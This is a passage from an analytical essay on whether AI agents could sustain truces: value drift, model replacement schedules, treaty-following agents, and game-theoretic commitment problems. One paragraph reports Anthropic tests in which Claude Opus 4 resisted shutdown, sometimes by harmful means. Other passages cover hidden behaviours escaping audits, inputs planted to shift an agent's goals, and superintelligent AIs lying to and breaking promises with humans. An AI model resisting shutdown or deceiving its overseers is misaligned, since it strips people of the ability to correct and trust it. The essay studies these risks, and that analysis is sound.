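Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think an institution run by AI systems could survive some drift in its individual members. They argue that, with sufficiently advanced AI, such an institution could pursue almost any chosen values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

Storing values is easier than keeping them fixed as a system learns. An institution can keep many digital copies and restore any that are damaged, and the chance that random local damage alters most of them falls exponentially with the number of copies. It can protect calculations in a similar way, by running each step on several machines and using the most common result. It could even store a whole AI system, which could judge cases that nobody considered when the institution began. But error correction can't stop a system's values from shifting as a result of a new experience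 that it processed correctly.

To deal with this, the institution could often return its systems to an earlier, thoroughly tested state. For an important decision, it could start a fresh copy of the original system, tell it only what it needs to know and let it decide. But whoever writes the briefing can steer the decision. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore suggest starting several copies, giving them different summaries with the arguments in different orders, and letting some of them advise on how to brief the others. During a truce, the most important part of the briefing might be whether the rival is preparing to attack. A fresh copy that received a false report could order a strike even though its goal had not changed.

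Some jobs require long experience, which a reset would erase. For these jobs, less experienced copies could supervise the experienced one, approve its proposals and retest it periodically. The supervisors might not understand everything it did, but they could stop it from doing anything catastrophic. If the institution had good enough tools, it could also look inside its systems for signs that they had begun to doubt its principles.

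Finally, many copies could vote. Suppose each of five copies has a 10% chance of drifting, independently of the others. The chance that at least three of them drift is

$$10(0.1)^3(0.9)^2 + 5(0.1)^4(0.9) + (0.1)^5 \approx 0.0086$$

or 0.86%. If a single cause moves all five together, the vote doesn't help and the chance remains 10%. The middle row below shows what happens if there is a 2% chance that a common cause moves every copy, and independent causes make up the rest of each copy's 10% risk:

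| Cause of drift | One copy | Majority of 5 | Majority of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent for each copy | 10% | 0.86% | under 0.0001% |
| Partly common | 10% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| Common to all | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Adding copies soon stops helping if their drift has even a small common cause. Copies of one AI system are likely to share causes of drift, because they have the same weights and may read the same reports. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman recommend using voting only to counter drift that is effectively random, and suggest giving the voters slightly different backgrounds. The parties to a truce could also use voters built by different companies, but these might disagree about the goal from the start.

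They suggest that a cautious institution could keep its systems from encountering arguments or information that reliably change their values. In the extreme case, it could halt progress in philosophy and technology altogether. They think it more likely than not that these measures together could practically eliminate internal drift, though they admit they can't identify and rule out every possible source.

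### Safeguards between rivals

The claim about millions of years assumes an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance. Parties to a truce lack this by definition, since a party that had it would face no threat from the other.

Dominance makes the safeguards practical. A dominant institution can use slow, inefficient systems that it understands well, because it can ban better ones. It can also stop learning for a century without losing a war. If one party to a truce constantly reset its systems and refused to let them learn, a rival that took more risks would overtake it. That shift in power would itself be a danger, as Werner found for states.

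A dominant institution can also keep harmful inputs away from its systems, but in a truce, the rival may write those inputs. Arike and colleagues acknowledge that people could use their findings to steer AI systems away from their intended purposes. If a rival found a message that made an agent's goals drift, it could send that message to all the copies at once, and a vote among them would fail because they would drift together.

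Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that groups with different values could design a joint AI system and give it the military power to enforce a compromise between them. This is close to Dai's merger and could satisfy the assumption of dominance. But the system would be a higher power over both sides, so their agreement would no longer be a truce in the sense used here.

Rivals that preferred to keep their own forces could agree to modify their systems less often. If each rewrite had a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing a system's goals, going from 100 rewrites a year to 10 would cut the yearly risk from 9.5% to about 1%. Neither side would fall behind as long as both kept to the limit, but each would need a way to check that the other wasn't improving a second system in secret.

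## Successor systems as the counterpart of regime change

An owner can replace an AI system whose goals never drifted, and its successor may treat a truce differently because it pursues different goals, just as a new government may. AI agents don't face elections or die of old age, but whether they escape regime change depends on how often their owners replace them and how much changes each time.

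### How long a model stays in service

Developers replace their models often. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives the dates on which the company withdrew its Claude models from sale or plans to do so. Eleven of these models have a date in their names, close to the date of their release. Counting from the date in the name, their median time on sale is 14 months, and the range is 12 to 25 months. Models from OpenAI and Google have similar or somewhat longer lives, including some whose retirement is scheduled for the coming months:

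| Model | Version date | Retirement | Months on sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | February 2024 | January 2026 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | February 2026 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | August 2026 | 12 |
| GPT-4o (one version) | August 2024 | January 2027 | 29 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026 | 16 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (first version) | May 2024 | May 2025 | 12 |
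| Gemini 2.0 Flash | February 2025 | June 2026 | 16 |

The median leaves out models with no retirement date yet, so it may be slightly too low. Even so, national leaders usually last much longer. An American president's four-year term would outlast three 14-month models in a row. North Korea has had three leaders since the 1953 armistice, while an AI party with a new system every 14 months would have had more than 60.

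AI models lose the lead long before they are withdrawn from sale. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index of capability, and its *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that GPT-4 topped the index for roughly a year after March 2023, longer than any model since. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top model has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks. A state that always wanted the best system would have to replace it about seven times a year.

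How long a system controls a particular task, such as commanding a missile defence, matters more for a truce than how long the system is on sale. A system could lose a task while it is still on sale. Google, for example, offers model names that always point to the latest stable version, so a task can pass to a new system without its owner deciding anything. A system could also keep a task long after it would normally be retired. Companies retire models largely because of cost, which grows roughly in line with the number of models they serve, according to Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025). A government that needed only one system for one job could run it on its own machines for decades.

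Companies don't always switch a model off when they retire it from sale, either. OpenAI may give some customers dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date. The Decoder reports that paying subscribers kept access to Claude Opus 3 after its retirement.

In the earlier example of a dictatorship, changes of ruling coalition added 0.5% a year to the hazard. An AI party that replaces its system every 14 months has a replacement rate (r) of about 0.86 a year. To match the dictatorship, it must keep the chance that a replacement ends the agreement (q) to about 0.6%, or 1 in 170. This part of the hazard doesn't fall as the truce ages unless replacements become safer.

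### What a replacement can change

Outsiders can tamper with the data used to train a new model. *Treaty-Following AI*, a law article on how AI agents could help states keep their treaties, describes the Pravda network, a group of websites and social media accounts. Studies in 2025 found the network producing as many as 10,000 pro-Russian propaganda articles a day, probably to influence language models. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated false narratives at least 33% of the time. A rival, or a faction within the owner's government, could use the same method to shape how the next system interprets a truce.

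The developer may also revise its written specification of how the model should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution or OpenAI's Model Spec. Someone rewriting a paragraph for an unrelated reason could remove a restraint.

An owner can also change an agent's instructions without replacing the model. Rewriting the text that precedes every task can take just a few minutes and leaves the weights as they were, so an inspector who checks only the weights would miss the change.

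Finally, a successor may have the same goals as its predecessor but be more capable, and so may find ways around an agreement that the older system missed. *Treaty-Following AI* raises the possibility that an agent with enough legal skill could justify its actions so well that nobody could detect the flaw in its argument. Greater capability can also make an attack more tempting, even for an agent that reads the agreement honestly.

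### Comparing versions of one model family

Researchers have begun to measure how much models change between versions, though mostly in settings far from war. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, ran identical tests on models that several companies released over four years. Whether a model held its position under pressure depended on its generation, and how it did so depended on the company that built it. If that pattern holds, a truce partner's next model may be recognisably from the same company but give in to pressure that the previous one resisted.

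Parikh also gave coding agents an instruction that contradicted the documentation in their repository. Their position resembles that of an agent whose new government orders it to break a standing treaty. Some agents always followed the instruction without mentioning the contradiction, and others never did. The same model could behave differently in a different harness, the software that connects it to its tools and tasks, so an owner might change an agent's conduct without replacing the model.

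*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compares several generations of the Qwen, Llama and GPT families on psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic human values. Within a generation of Qwen models, the larger ones had less scattered values that pointed more consistently in one direction. A larger successor may therefore be easier to predict once its rival has tested it, but it could consistently pursue values that its predecessor didn't have.

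A model can also change while its name stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. OpenAI can update the model behind that name, so the researchers may have tested two different systems.

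To tell whether a model has changed, a verifier needs to know how much an unchanged model's answers vary. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) repeated identical prompts after two to four weeks and found that Claude's answers agreed 97.5% to 98.8% of the time. A GPT model's answers agreed only 85.6% of the time, after just days. At those rates, a verifier would expect 12 to 25 differences in 1,000 test decisions from an unchanged Claude model and 144 from an unchanged GPT model. A successor that would act differently in only five of those decisions, perhaps including whether to attack, could easily pass unnoticed unless the verifier repeated every question many times.

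Some traits may pass from one model to the next through training data, because developers often train new models partly on text that older ones wrote. In what researchers call subliminal learning, a model trained on another's output picks up some of the other model's preferences even though the text doesn't visibly express them. *Treaty-Following AI* mentions this as a risk when agents exchange messages. A successor might inherit a habit of restraint this way, but it could equally inherit a hidden hostility, and an inspector reading the training text would see neither.

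The outgoing system may also try to influence what replaces it. Anthropic reports that in fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced shutdown, especially if its replacement didn't share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means but resorted to harmful ones when the scenario left it no alternative. An agent like this might protect a truce by resisting a warlike successor, but it might also resist a harmless replacement that both sides had agreed on, turning a routine handover into a crisis.

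### Whose promise it is

A truce made by an AI agent could bind the weights the agent was running on, the developer that trained them, or the state or firm that deploys them.

If the promise binds only the weights, it lapses when the owner switches to another model. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models for at least the lifetime of the company, so someone could in principle bring the original party back. But a promise made by a model now in storage doesn't restrain the system that controls the weapons.

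If the developer is bound, a truce between two states could depend on a company's product schedule. Anthropic gives customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and doesn't commit to keeping any current model on sale beyond 9 November 2027. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or legal compliance requires a faster withdrawal, but may give as little as two weeks for preview models. These periods suit software customers who need to test a replacement, but a rival that needs to be sure a new system won't attack would probably want longer.

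*Treaty-Following AI* treats the state as the party bound by a treaty and the AI agent as part of the machinery through which the state acts. It argues that the agent's actions should count legally as the state's own. It considers giving agents their own legal personality under international law, but rejects the idea because it would separate the agent from the state and blur the state's responsibility. This fits existing treaty practice, in which a state's treaties normally remain in force when its government changes.

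The paper also describes a loophole. A sophisticated agent might reason that it is free to ignore the treaty because it never signed it and isn't legally an agent of the state that did. The paper suggests that the treaty should expressly cover the agents each state uses, either as registered model families or as particular registered instances. The choice would matter whenever a system is replaced, because a treaty that named one instance would not cover its successor. A lasting truce would therefore need wording that covers any system that takes over the role.

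Private companies can't sign treaties, but a treaty could oblige states to make companies in their territory build compliant agents. Companies could also agree among themselves to bind their agents to shared rules. Such a pact would lack the legal continuity of a state, and could lapse if one of the companies failed or changed owners.

### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

The article's central proposal addresses human regime change. A treaty-following agent carries out the orders of its principal, the state it works for, unless an order would breach a designated treaty. In the simplest design, the agent reasons in writing before it acts. It looks for treaty provisions that its goal or plan might violate and interprets them, consulting other legal sources or a designated tribunal's rulings if the text is unclear. It then estimates the chance of a breach and refuses to act if that chance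 exceeds an agreed level.

Suppose a treaty-following agent controls a country's missiles, and a general seizes power there. He orders an attack across the ceasefire line, and the agent refuses. Human soldiers sometimes refuse such orders too, or leak the plan, or hesitate because they fear prosecution. The paper argues that an agent loyal only to its government would have no such scruples or fears, so ordinary AI agents could make treaties easier to break. A treaty-following agent would restore some of the resistance lost when AI agents replace soldiers.

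But the general could get around it in several ways. For example, he could withdraw from the treaty, after which an attack would no longer breach it. The paper leaves open when and how such treaties should permit withdrawal. A truce could require a year's notice of withdrawal, and the agent could keep refusing until the year was up.

The general could also give the job to agents outside the treaty, perhaps in another ministry or a private company. The paper discusses extending the treaty to all the agents a state deploys, or to all agents in its territory. It predicts that rivals could find most large hidden data centres by watching the electricity grid or through ordinary espionage, though a single copy of an agent on a few machines would be hard to detect.

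The most direct route would be to retrain the agent or replace it with one that obeys. Here the authors offer several possible defences:

- Inspectors could check that the weights in use are unchanged from those of an approved treaty-following model.
- Agents could regularly connect to a certified server, which would compare random samples of their legal judgements with those of a third party's agent.
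- The same kind of server could ensure that certified models stay locked against changes.
- The treaty could require AI systems that work on government AI research to make every later version comply as well.

The paper casts doubt on the last of these. The systems would need so much access and authority that most states would probably refuse, and a system with bad aims could abuse those powers. The paper also says that keeping successive generations of models compliant is an open problem, and that today's agents are too brittle for the scheme in any case. For instance, the legal scholars Deeks and Hollis found that language models could describe the right method for identifying customary international law and then fail to use it.

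If the checks worked, the general could still break the truce, but he would have to replace the system first, and inspectors could see him doing it. Suppose he needs three months to retrain and install a new system, and inspectors notice the change after one. The rival then has two months to negotiate, seek outside help or prepare its defences. A demilitarized zone similarly gives warning without forcing either side to keep the peace.

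For an agent with human owners, changes of system also come on top of changes of government:

$$h_{\text{ruler}} = r_{\text{system}}\,q_{\text{system}} + r_{\text{owner}}\,q_{\text{owner}}$$

The dictatorship in the earlier example has a hazard of 0.5% a year. If treaty-following agents cut the chance that a new ruling coalition breaks the truce from 10% to 1%, the hazard from regime change falls to 0.05% a year. But if the agents are replaced every 14 months and each replacement has a 0.5% chance of breaking the truce, that adds 0.43% a year, for a total of 0.48%. Agents that restrain new rulers very well could therefore lose nearly all the benefit through their own turnover.

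An agent with no human owner would choose its own successors, but it would have to approve a system that it can't fully predict.

### Keeping the original weights in charge

The simplest remedy is to forbid replacing the system that made the promise. The rival could verify this comparatively easily, because it would only need to confirm that the same weights are still running and that the instructions around them haven't changed. Keeping one old model would also cost little compared with keeping all of a developer's models.

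The larger drawback is lost competitiveness. With a median lead of seven weeks, a frozen system would probably fall behind the best available one within months. The owner also couldn't repair its flaws without breaking the rule, even if a rival found an input that made it fail.

A frozen agent might even struggle to follow its own treaty, because the ordinary rules of treaty interpretation require a reader to consider later agreements between the parties. *Treaty-Following AI* therefore predicts that agents will need either frequent retraining or access to an up-to-date database. The database would work with frozen weights, as long as both sides can check what goes into it.

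The parties could give up less by freezing only the system that authorises an attack and upgrading the rest, much as a single agent could freeze that part of its own code. The original agent would keep a veto over the use of force, which works only if no weapon can fire without the agent's approval. The newer systems that supply its information might also learn how to persuade it to approve an attack.

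### Letting the rival check each successor

Alternatively, each side could wait to replace its system until the other had examined the new one. Examiners could give the old and new systems the same decisions to make and focus on the ones where the systems differ. OpenAI already advises customers to run representative requests through both models and compare the results before switching.

If examining a successor system takes three months, a party that upgrades every 14 months spends about a fifth of its time with a better system it isn't allowed to use. It must also show its newest and most valuable model to a rival it might have to fight, and that rival has a motive to look for reasons to postpone the handover.

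Examiners would miss some dangerous successors. Suppose 1 in 100 new systems would break the truce, and the parties replace a system every 14 months. Without examinations, the risk of a break is 0.86% a year, and the truce has a 42% chance of lasting a century if nothing else ends it. If examiners catch 58% of the dangerous systems, the best result in the *AuditBench* experiments on hidden behaviours, the risk falls to 0.36% a year and the chance of lasting a century rises to 70%. If they catch only 22.2%, the average for the hardest models in those experiments, the chance is 51%.

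Replacing systems less often helps at least as much. At one replacement every five years, the chance of survival would be 82% even without examinations. Two rivals could probably agree on a slow schedule more easily than they could greatly improve their auditors.

### Giving successors a goal of keeping inherited promises

The third remedy is to build each new system so that it treats its predecessor's agreements as its own. This remedy reduces competitiveness the least, since it restricts only what the agreement forbids and lets capability grow freely. The agent would need some computing power for legal reasoning. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests reducing that amount by letting the agent consult records of how other agents handled similar cases.

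A shared tribunal could help successor systems inherit the meaning of a promise as well as its text. The article proposes that the tribunal rule on both real disputes and hypothetical cases, and that agents could follow its decisions. A new system would then have a record showing, for example, that the parties had long treated jamming a satellite as an attack. The outgoing system might add its own account of what the promise meant. Anthropic already interviews models before it retires them and records their preferences about future models, although it doesn't commit to acting on those preferences.

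The weakness of this remedy is that the owner decides which goal the successor gets. An owner who regrets the agreement can leave the goal out, or word it loosely enough to allow a breach. The rival therefore still has to examine the successor, and the remedy is more useful as something to check for than as a replacement for checking. The remedy would also pass on bad bargains. If a successor were permanently bound by terms its owner accepted in a moment of weakness, the owner would have a growing reason to replace it with a system that isn't bound.

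A successor system need not inherit the distrust its predecessor earned. In McGillivray and Smith's model of human leaders, foreign states resume cooperation when a cheating leader leaves office. Similarly, an owner whose system broke a truce could retire it and let the rival examine a replacement. This would reassure the rival only if the fault lay in the old system. If the owner had ordered the breach, replacing the system would leave the party responsible in charge.

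### When only one side upgrades

Suppose A installs a much more capable system and B keeps its old one. A can now inspect B's system better, but B may no longer be able to inspect A's. B's confidence in the truce would fall even if A had no hostile plans.

Truces that rely on programs reading one another could fail more abruptly. If B's program holds fire only against exact copies of itself, it would attack as soon as A changed its code. FairBot accepts different code if it can prove that the other program will hold fire, but if A's new program is longer, that proof may exceed B's limit on proof length. B would then have to change its own system, by raising the limit, before A's handover.

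A treaty could provide for this. *Treaty-Following AI* points out that agents can work with far more detailed texts than human officials can, including different obligations for each side and rules that take effect only when a particular technology appears. A truce could use such rules to require whichever side upgrades first to accept stricter inspection or give the other side a comparable system. Either requirement would reassure B but take away part of what A hoped to gain by upgrading.

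The parties could also upgrade on the same day, which would keep them roughly equal if their new systems are equally good. But both would then enter the riskiest period at once, and the two new systems would have no history of dealing with each other. Taking turns would leave one experienced system in place at each handover, but would make the parties temporarily unequal. Taking turns seems safer while each upgrade is small, because the side that waits gives up little. If a single upgrade could decide a war, neither side is likely to agree to go second.

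## When an unchanged goal calls for betrayal

Suppose one AI system stays in charge for a century and its goal never changes. Its rival still can't count on it to keep a truce, because the system will do whatever best serves its goal at the time, and that can change from keeping the truce to breaking it.

### Plans that their own maker abandons

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) found that a planner with constant preferences can still want to abandon its own best plan, which economists call time inconsistency. The planner in the model knows exactly what each policy will do, so it isn't correcting a mistake when it changes course.

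One of their examples is a flood plain where the government would prefer that nobody lived. If people knew the government would never build dams and levees there, they would live elsewhere. But once houses are there, protecting them is the best policy by the government's own unchanged preferences. People foresee this, so they build houses, and the government pays for the dams. Patents raise the same problem. The promise of a patent encourages people to invent things, but once an invention exists, it is more efficient to let everyone use it freely.

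In the two-period version of the model, S is the planner's objective, π₂ is its policy in the second period, and x₁ and x₂ are the decisions other people make in each period. Those people follow rules X₁ and X₂, which take the planner's policies into account. The best second-period policy, if the planner could fix it in advance, satisfies

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial \pi_2} + \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial \pi_2} + \frac{\partial X_1}{\partial \pi_2}\left[\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_1} + \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial x_1}\right] = 0$$

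The last term is the effect the policy has beforehand, because people expect it. When the second period arrives, x₁ is already in the past, so the planner drops that term and a different policy becomes best. Kydland and Prescott stress that the planner considers the whole future at every step, so it isn't short-sighted.

A truce can fail in the same way. Suppose A promises not to attack if B dismantles its defences. Under A's goal, attacking a defenceless B scores 10, a truce in which B has disarmed scores 8, and a truce in which B stays armed scores 5. A would like B to believe the promise, but once B disarms, A does better by attacking. B can read A's goal and foresees this, so it keeps its defences and A gets only 5. If something had prevented A from attacking, B would have disarmed and A would have got 8. A law against building houses would solve the problem in the flood plain, but the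 parties to a truce have no lawmaker above them.

### When one side is about to grow stronger

Fearon explained commitment problems using assumptions very close to those behind the case for AI truces. In his account, states hide nothing from each other and their "motivations never change", yet they may still go to war. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, traced several versions of this problem to the same cause, a large and rapid change in relative strength.

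Suppose two agents, A and B, divide 1 unit of resources a year for ten years. Either can start a war, which costs each side 0.5 and gives the winner everything from then on. A would win a war now with probability 0.5, but from year two its chance falls to 0.1. If A attacks now, it can expect

$$0.5 \times 10 - 0.5 = 4.5$$

B can expect the same. So both would prefer a peace that gives each of them 5 over the ten years. B could give A the whole unit in the first year and promise it 4 more over the next nine.

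But from year two, B could expect 0.9 × 9 − 0.5 = 7.6 from a war. B won't accept less than that in peace, which leaves A at most 9 − 7.6 = 1.4. Even if A gets everything in the first year, it gets at most 1 + 1.4 = 2.4 from peace. A therefore attacks at once, although both goals are constant and both sides know them.

If A's later chance of winning were 0.45, B could expect only 0.55 × 9 − 0.5 = 4.45 from fighting in year two. A could then get up to 1 + 4.55 = 5.55 from peace, so a deal exists. If p is A's chance of winning from year two, A can get up to 1.5 + 9p from peace, which is at least 4.5 when p is at least one-third.

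Powell describes the same problem in general terms. The weaker side must promise the stronger side enough to prevent an attack, but it will want to break that promise once it has grown strong. B may sincerely wish it could bind itself. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, on the blog Political Violence at a Glance, explains that both sides would prefer a guarantee to a war, but both know the guarantee would be worthless once the rising side dominates.

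The speed of the change matters as much as its size. Suppose A's chance of winning falls by 0.05 a year, from 0.5 in the first year to 0.05 in the tenth. A ends up even weaker than in the first example, but the truce can survive. B gives A 0.95 in the first year and 0.1 less in each later year, for a total of 5. At every point, each side can expect 0.5 more from continued peace than from war.

Goldstein therefore proposes capping increases in AI capabilities to make war between AI and humans less likely. The same logic would apply to two AI agents, since each upgrade may change their relative strength. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's reasoning to states and finds a significant risk that they will fight a pre-emptive war before one of them develops superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans). Werner found that changes in relative capabilities were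 the main reason past wars between states resumed.

### Surprise attacks and the cost of staying armed

A truce can be unstable even if nobody expects the balance of power to change, because a side may gain by attacking first. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to leave him alone. Repeated dealings don't help, because a gunslinger who is shot in the back can't retaliate.

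Let p_f be A's chance of winning if it strikes first and p_s its chance if B does. If the prize is worth 1 and war costs the two sides c_A and c_B, a peaceful division that neither wants to break exists only if

$$p_f - p_s \le c_A + c_B$$

Suppose war costs each side 0.1, and A's chance of winning is 0.55 if it strikes first and 0.45 if it is struck first. The gap is 0.1, and any division that gives A between 45% and 55% is stable. If the chances are instead 0.7 and 0.3, the gap is 0.4 and no division is stable, although an even split would still be better for both sides than war. Protecting each side's forces from a surprise attack would help, but checking each other's goals wouldn't.

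Powell adds that peace can be expensive because both sides have to keep paying for the weapons that deter an attack. Suppose each side gets half a unit a year and spends 0.1 of it on weapons. War would cost each side 0.5 and give it an even chance of winning everything, after which the winner could disarm. Over T years, peace is worth 0.4T to each side and war is worth 0.5T − 0.5, so war is worth more when T is greater than 5.

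This result is worrying for agents that expect to exist for a very long time. An agent with a permanent goal may count all future arms costs, including those fifty years away that a president might ignore. Verifiable conduct could help, because rivals that can watch each other need fewer weapons. If the cost of arms fell to 0.02 a year, war would be more attractive only over periods longer than 25 years.

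Better knowledge of a rival's goal can lead to war. Powell points to Britain in the 1930s, which made concessions while it was unsure how much Hitler wanted. It became more willing to fight as it grew confident that no concession it could accept would satisfy him. Similarly, if an inspector proves that an AI agent wants everything, the agent's rival may decide to attack while it still can.

### How a goal treats a gamble

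Two agents may want the same resources but accept different levels of risk to get them. Suppose a truce gives an agent a fixed 40% of all resources, while war would destroy 10% of the total and give the agent an even chance of winning the remaining 90%. If the agent values resources linearly (twice as much is twice as good), the truce is worth 0.4 to it and war is worth 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, so it fights.

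For an agent whose utility is the square root of its resources, each additional unit is worth less than the one before. It scores the truce at √0.4 ≈ 0.63 and the war at 0.5 × √0.9 ≈ 0.47, so it keeps the truce. An agent whose utility is the square of its resources would take larger risks than either:

| Utility of a share x | Score for a certain 40% | Score for war | Smallest share it would accept instead of war |
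|---|---|---|---|
| √x | 0.63 | 0.47 | 22.5% |
| x | 0.40 | 0.45 | 45% |
| x² | 0.16 | 0.405 | 63.6% |

Two agents of the last kind can't divide the resources peacefully, because each demands more than half. But Powell shows that even when both sides like risk, there is a deal they both prefer to war. If they trusted the loser to accept the result, they could draw lots for everything, as with prizes that can't be divided. Each agent would score the lottery at 0.5, compared with 0.405 for war.

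An inspector therefore has to learn how much would satisfy an agent as well as what it wants, because the amount can matter just as much. If an agent needs 30% of the resources for its project and has no use for the rest, it will accept 40%. If it needs half, it gains nothing from 40% and might as well gamble on getting more.

Designers could make truces safer by building agents whose goals have diminishing returns, but competition may discourage this. A rival that can read such an agent's goal knows the agent will accept 22.5%, so the rival may offer little more. A designer who expects hard bargaining therefore has a reason to build an agent willing to gamble.

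### Promises to humans

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares doubt that AI systems would keep promises to humans once they no longer needed them. In *AIs Won’t Keep Their Promises*, an essay on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine a young AI that doesn't care about humans but that humans could still shut down. The AI promises that if humans let it become a superintelligence, it will use a significant part of the universe's resources to build a future they would consider wonderful, but Yudkowsky and Soares think humans should refuse.

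They first argue that an AI probably won't value promise-keeping for its own sake. Humans who keep promises gain a good reputation. Evolution, they argue, could not easily produce people who keep only the promises that affect their reputation, so it produced a general dislike of lying and cheating instead. They doubt that AI training would do the same. Even humans often break promises when their side is much stronger, as when Europeans broke treaties with Native Americans who could no longer resist.

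One objection is that developers can train AI systems to keep promises. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that weaker AIs may keep deals for this reason, but they expect the habit to fail as a system becomes superintelligent. They cautiously compare the mature system to an adult who doesn't feel bound by promises made at the age of four. This part of the argument depends on the system's values changing as it becomes more capable. If its goals were stable and it really valued its promises early on, it would still value them later. Their prediction would then matter only for whether training had made the system value its promises in the first place.

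They also argue that a dominant AI would have no practical reason to keep its word, since nobody could punish it. Goldstein similarly argues that the losses from fighting shrink as one side becomes much stronger, and that when the difference in power is extreme, models of bargaining no longer apply, just as they don't apply to humans who step on ant-hills.

Humans could respond by asking for very little. Suppose they ask for 0.1% of the AI's resources, and the AI sees a 1% chance that it will lose everything if it breaks its promise, perhaps because it has misjudged its own strength. An AI that values resources linearly would keep the promise, since it would give up 0.1% by keeping it and lose 1% on average by breaking it. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence wouldn't give up even a small amount when it could simply lie. In this example, they would be right if the AI put the chance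 of losing everything below 0.1%, and an AI that had secured control of the world might well do so.

They also argue that humans couldn't recognise a binding commitment even if the AI could make one. They compare the humans to someone buying a used car who can't tell whether it works. If a working car is worth $10,000 and a broken one is worth nothing, the buyer should pay $8,000 only if the car has at least an 80% chance of working. But dishonest salesmen who can spot a gullible buyer will bring out the broken cars. An AI similarly has reason to keep only its deals with parties that can tell an honest partner from a dishonest one. It could offer humans tools for reading its mind, but they couldn't be sure the tools worked.

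Better interpretability research would weaken this argument, but it would have to improve greatly. Inspectors would need to examine a less capable system and predict how the superintelligence it grew into would make decisions. A more modest deal, in which humans kept the ability to shut the system down, would avoid the problem. The system would still have a practical reason to honour the deal, and humans wouldn't have to predict what it would do after gaining complete control.

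Yudkowsky and Soares are more hopeful about deals between two superintelligences, because each could read the other's mind and cooperate only with a partner that would keep its word. They cite FairBot, though they don't expect real AIs to rely on formal proofs. Leskelä's doubts about whether large trained systems can read each other apply here too.

If they are right, a truce depends on whether each party can understand its partner, and being an AI doesn't guarantee this. An AI that has fallen several generations behind its rival might be as easy to fool as a human. Truces between AI agents would then be safest while they remain about equally capable.

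### Good conduct before the stakes rise

Some invented numbers illustrate Leskelä's warning that good conduct is weak evidence while the stakes are low. Suppose half of all agents are loyal and the other half are waiting for a chance to win. Loyal agents always keep small promises, and 98% of those that are waiting also manage a perfect record. The chance that an agent with a perfect record is loyal is

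$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.98} \approx 50.5\%$$

so years of good conduct have told the rival almost nothing.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study a similar problem between states. They ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them, even if it gained an overwhelming advantage. One difficulty, which they call the type shift problem, is that a state's intentions may change as its officials change or become more ambitious. Another, the power shift problem, is that a state may become so strong that its earlier promises no longer restrain it. Stable goals would solve only the type shift problem for an AI agent.

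Their model shows which kinds of promise could work. A state knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, but its adversary doesn't. The state can accept a loss of m to signal restraint, and the adversary then decides whether to attack before the state gains its advantage. An aggressive state would gain V from using that advantage.

If a state loses m whatever it does, an aggressive state ends up with V − m by attacking and −m by holding back, so it still attacks. It also has more to gain than a restrained state from avoiding an early war, so it will willingly accept the loss to look peaceful. If the aggressive state loses m only when it breaks its promise, it gets V − m by attacking and 0 by holding back, so it keeps its promise if m is at least V.

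Making m large enough is difficult. Patell and Guest warn that powerful AI could create so much wealth that a penalty considered enormous today would seem trivial. A dominant state might also stop caring about its reputation.

### Making the promise part of the goal

An agent's own goal could include such a penalty if the agent valued keeping promises for its own sake. In the power-shift example, A will accept peace only if it can expect at least 4.5. It can get 1 in the first year, so B has to leave it 3.5 of the other nine units. B then keeps 5.5 but could expect 7.6 from a war, so it can expect to gain 2.1 by breaking the deal.

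If B's goal includes a penalty of at least 2.1 for a breach, B will keep the deal and A will have no reason to attack first. The penalty has to be in place, and A has to see it, before the balance of power changes.

A fixed penalty may become too small. If the resources to be divided became ten times as valuable after the agreement, B could expect 0.9 × 90 − 0.5 = 80.5 from a war in year two. If B had promised A only the original 3.5 units, peace would leave it 86.5, so it would keep the deal. But if it had promised A the same share of the larger total, 35 units, peace would leave it 55, and its gain from attacking would grow to 25.5. To prevent this, the penalty could grow with the resources at stake, or the goal could rank keeping the promise above everything else. No gain could outweigh an absolute rule, but the rule might stop the agent from defending itself if its rival exploited a loophole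 in the terms.

### Merging goals and transferring power gradually

Dai's proposed merger would remove the problem in another way. The two sides would agree now on how much weight a joint system gives each side's goals, and those weights would stay the same even if one side would otherwise have become stronger later.

The parties need to choose w, the weight on A's goal, carefully. If both sides value resources linearly, any weight above one-half gives all the resources to A, and any weight below it gives them all to B. At exactly one-half, every division scores equally well. The parties could add a rule for dividing the resources, or hold a lottery to decide whose goal the system will serve.

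With square-root utilities, the system would choose a division itself. The ratio of A's share to B's would be

$$\frac{x}{1-x} = \left(\frac{w}{1-w}\right)^2$$

so equal weights give each side half, and a weight of 0.6 gives A about 69%. The parties gain even more from merging if they want different things, because the joint system can give each of them the resources it values most.

Leskelä associates such mergers with compact, formal goals. Two of today's large trained systems might agree on how much weight each goal gets but still be unable to merge them, because neither could write its goal down.

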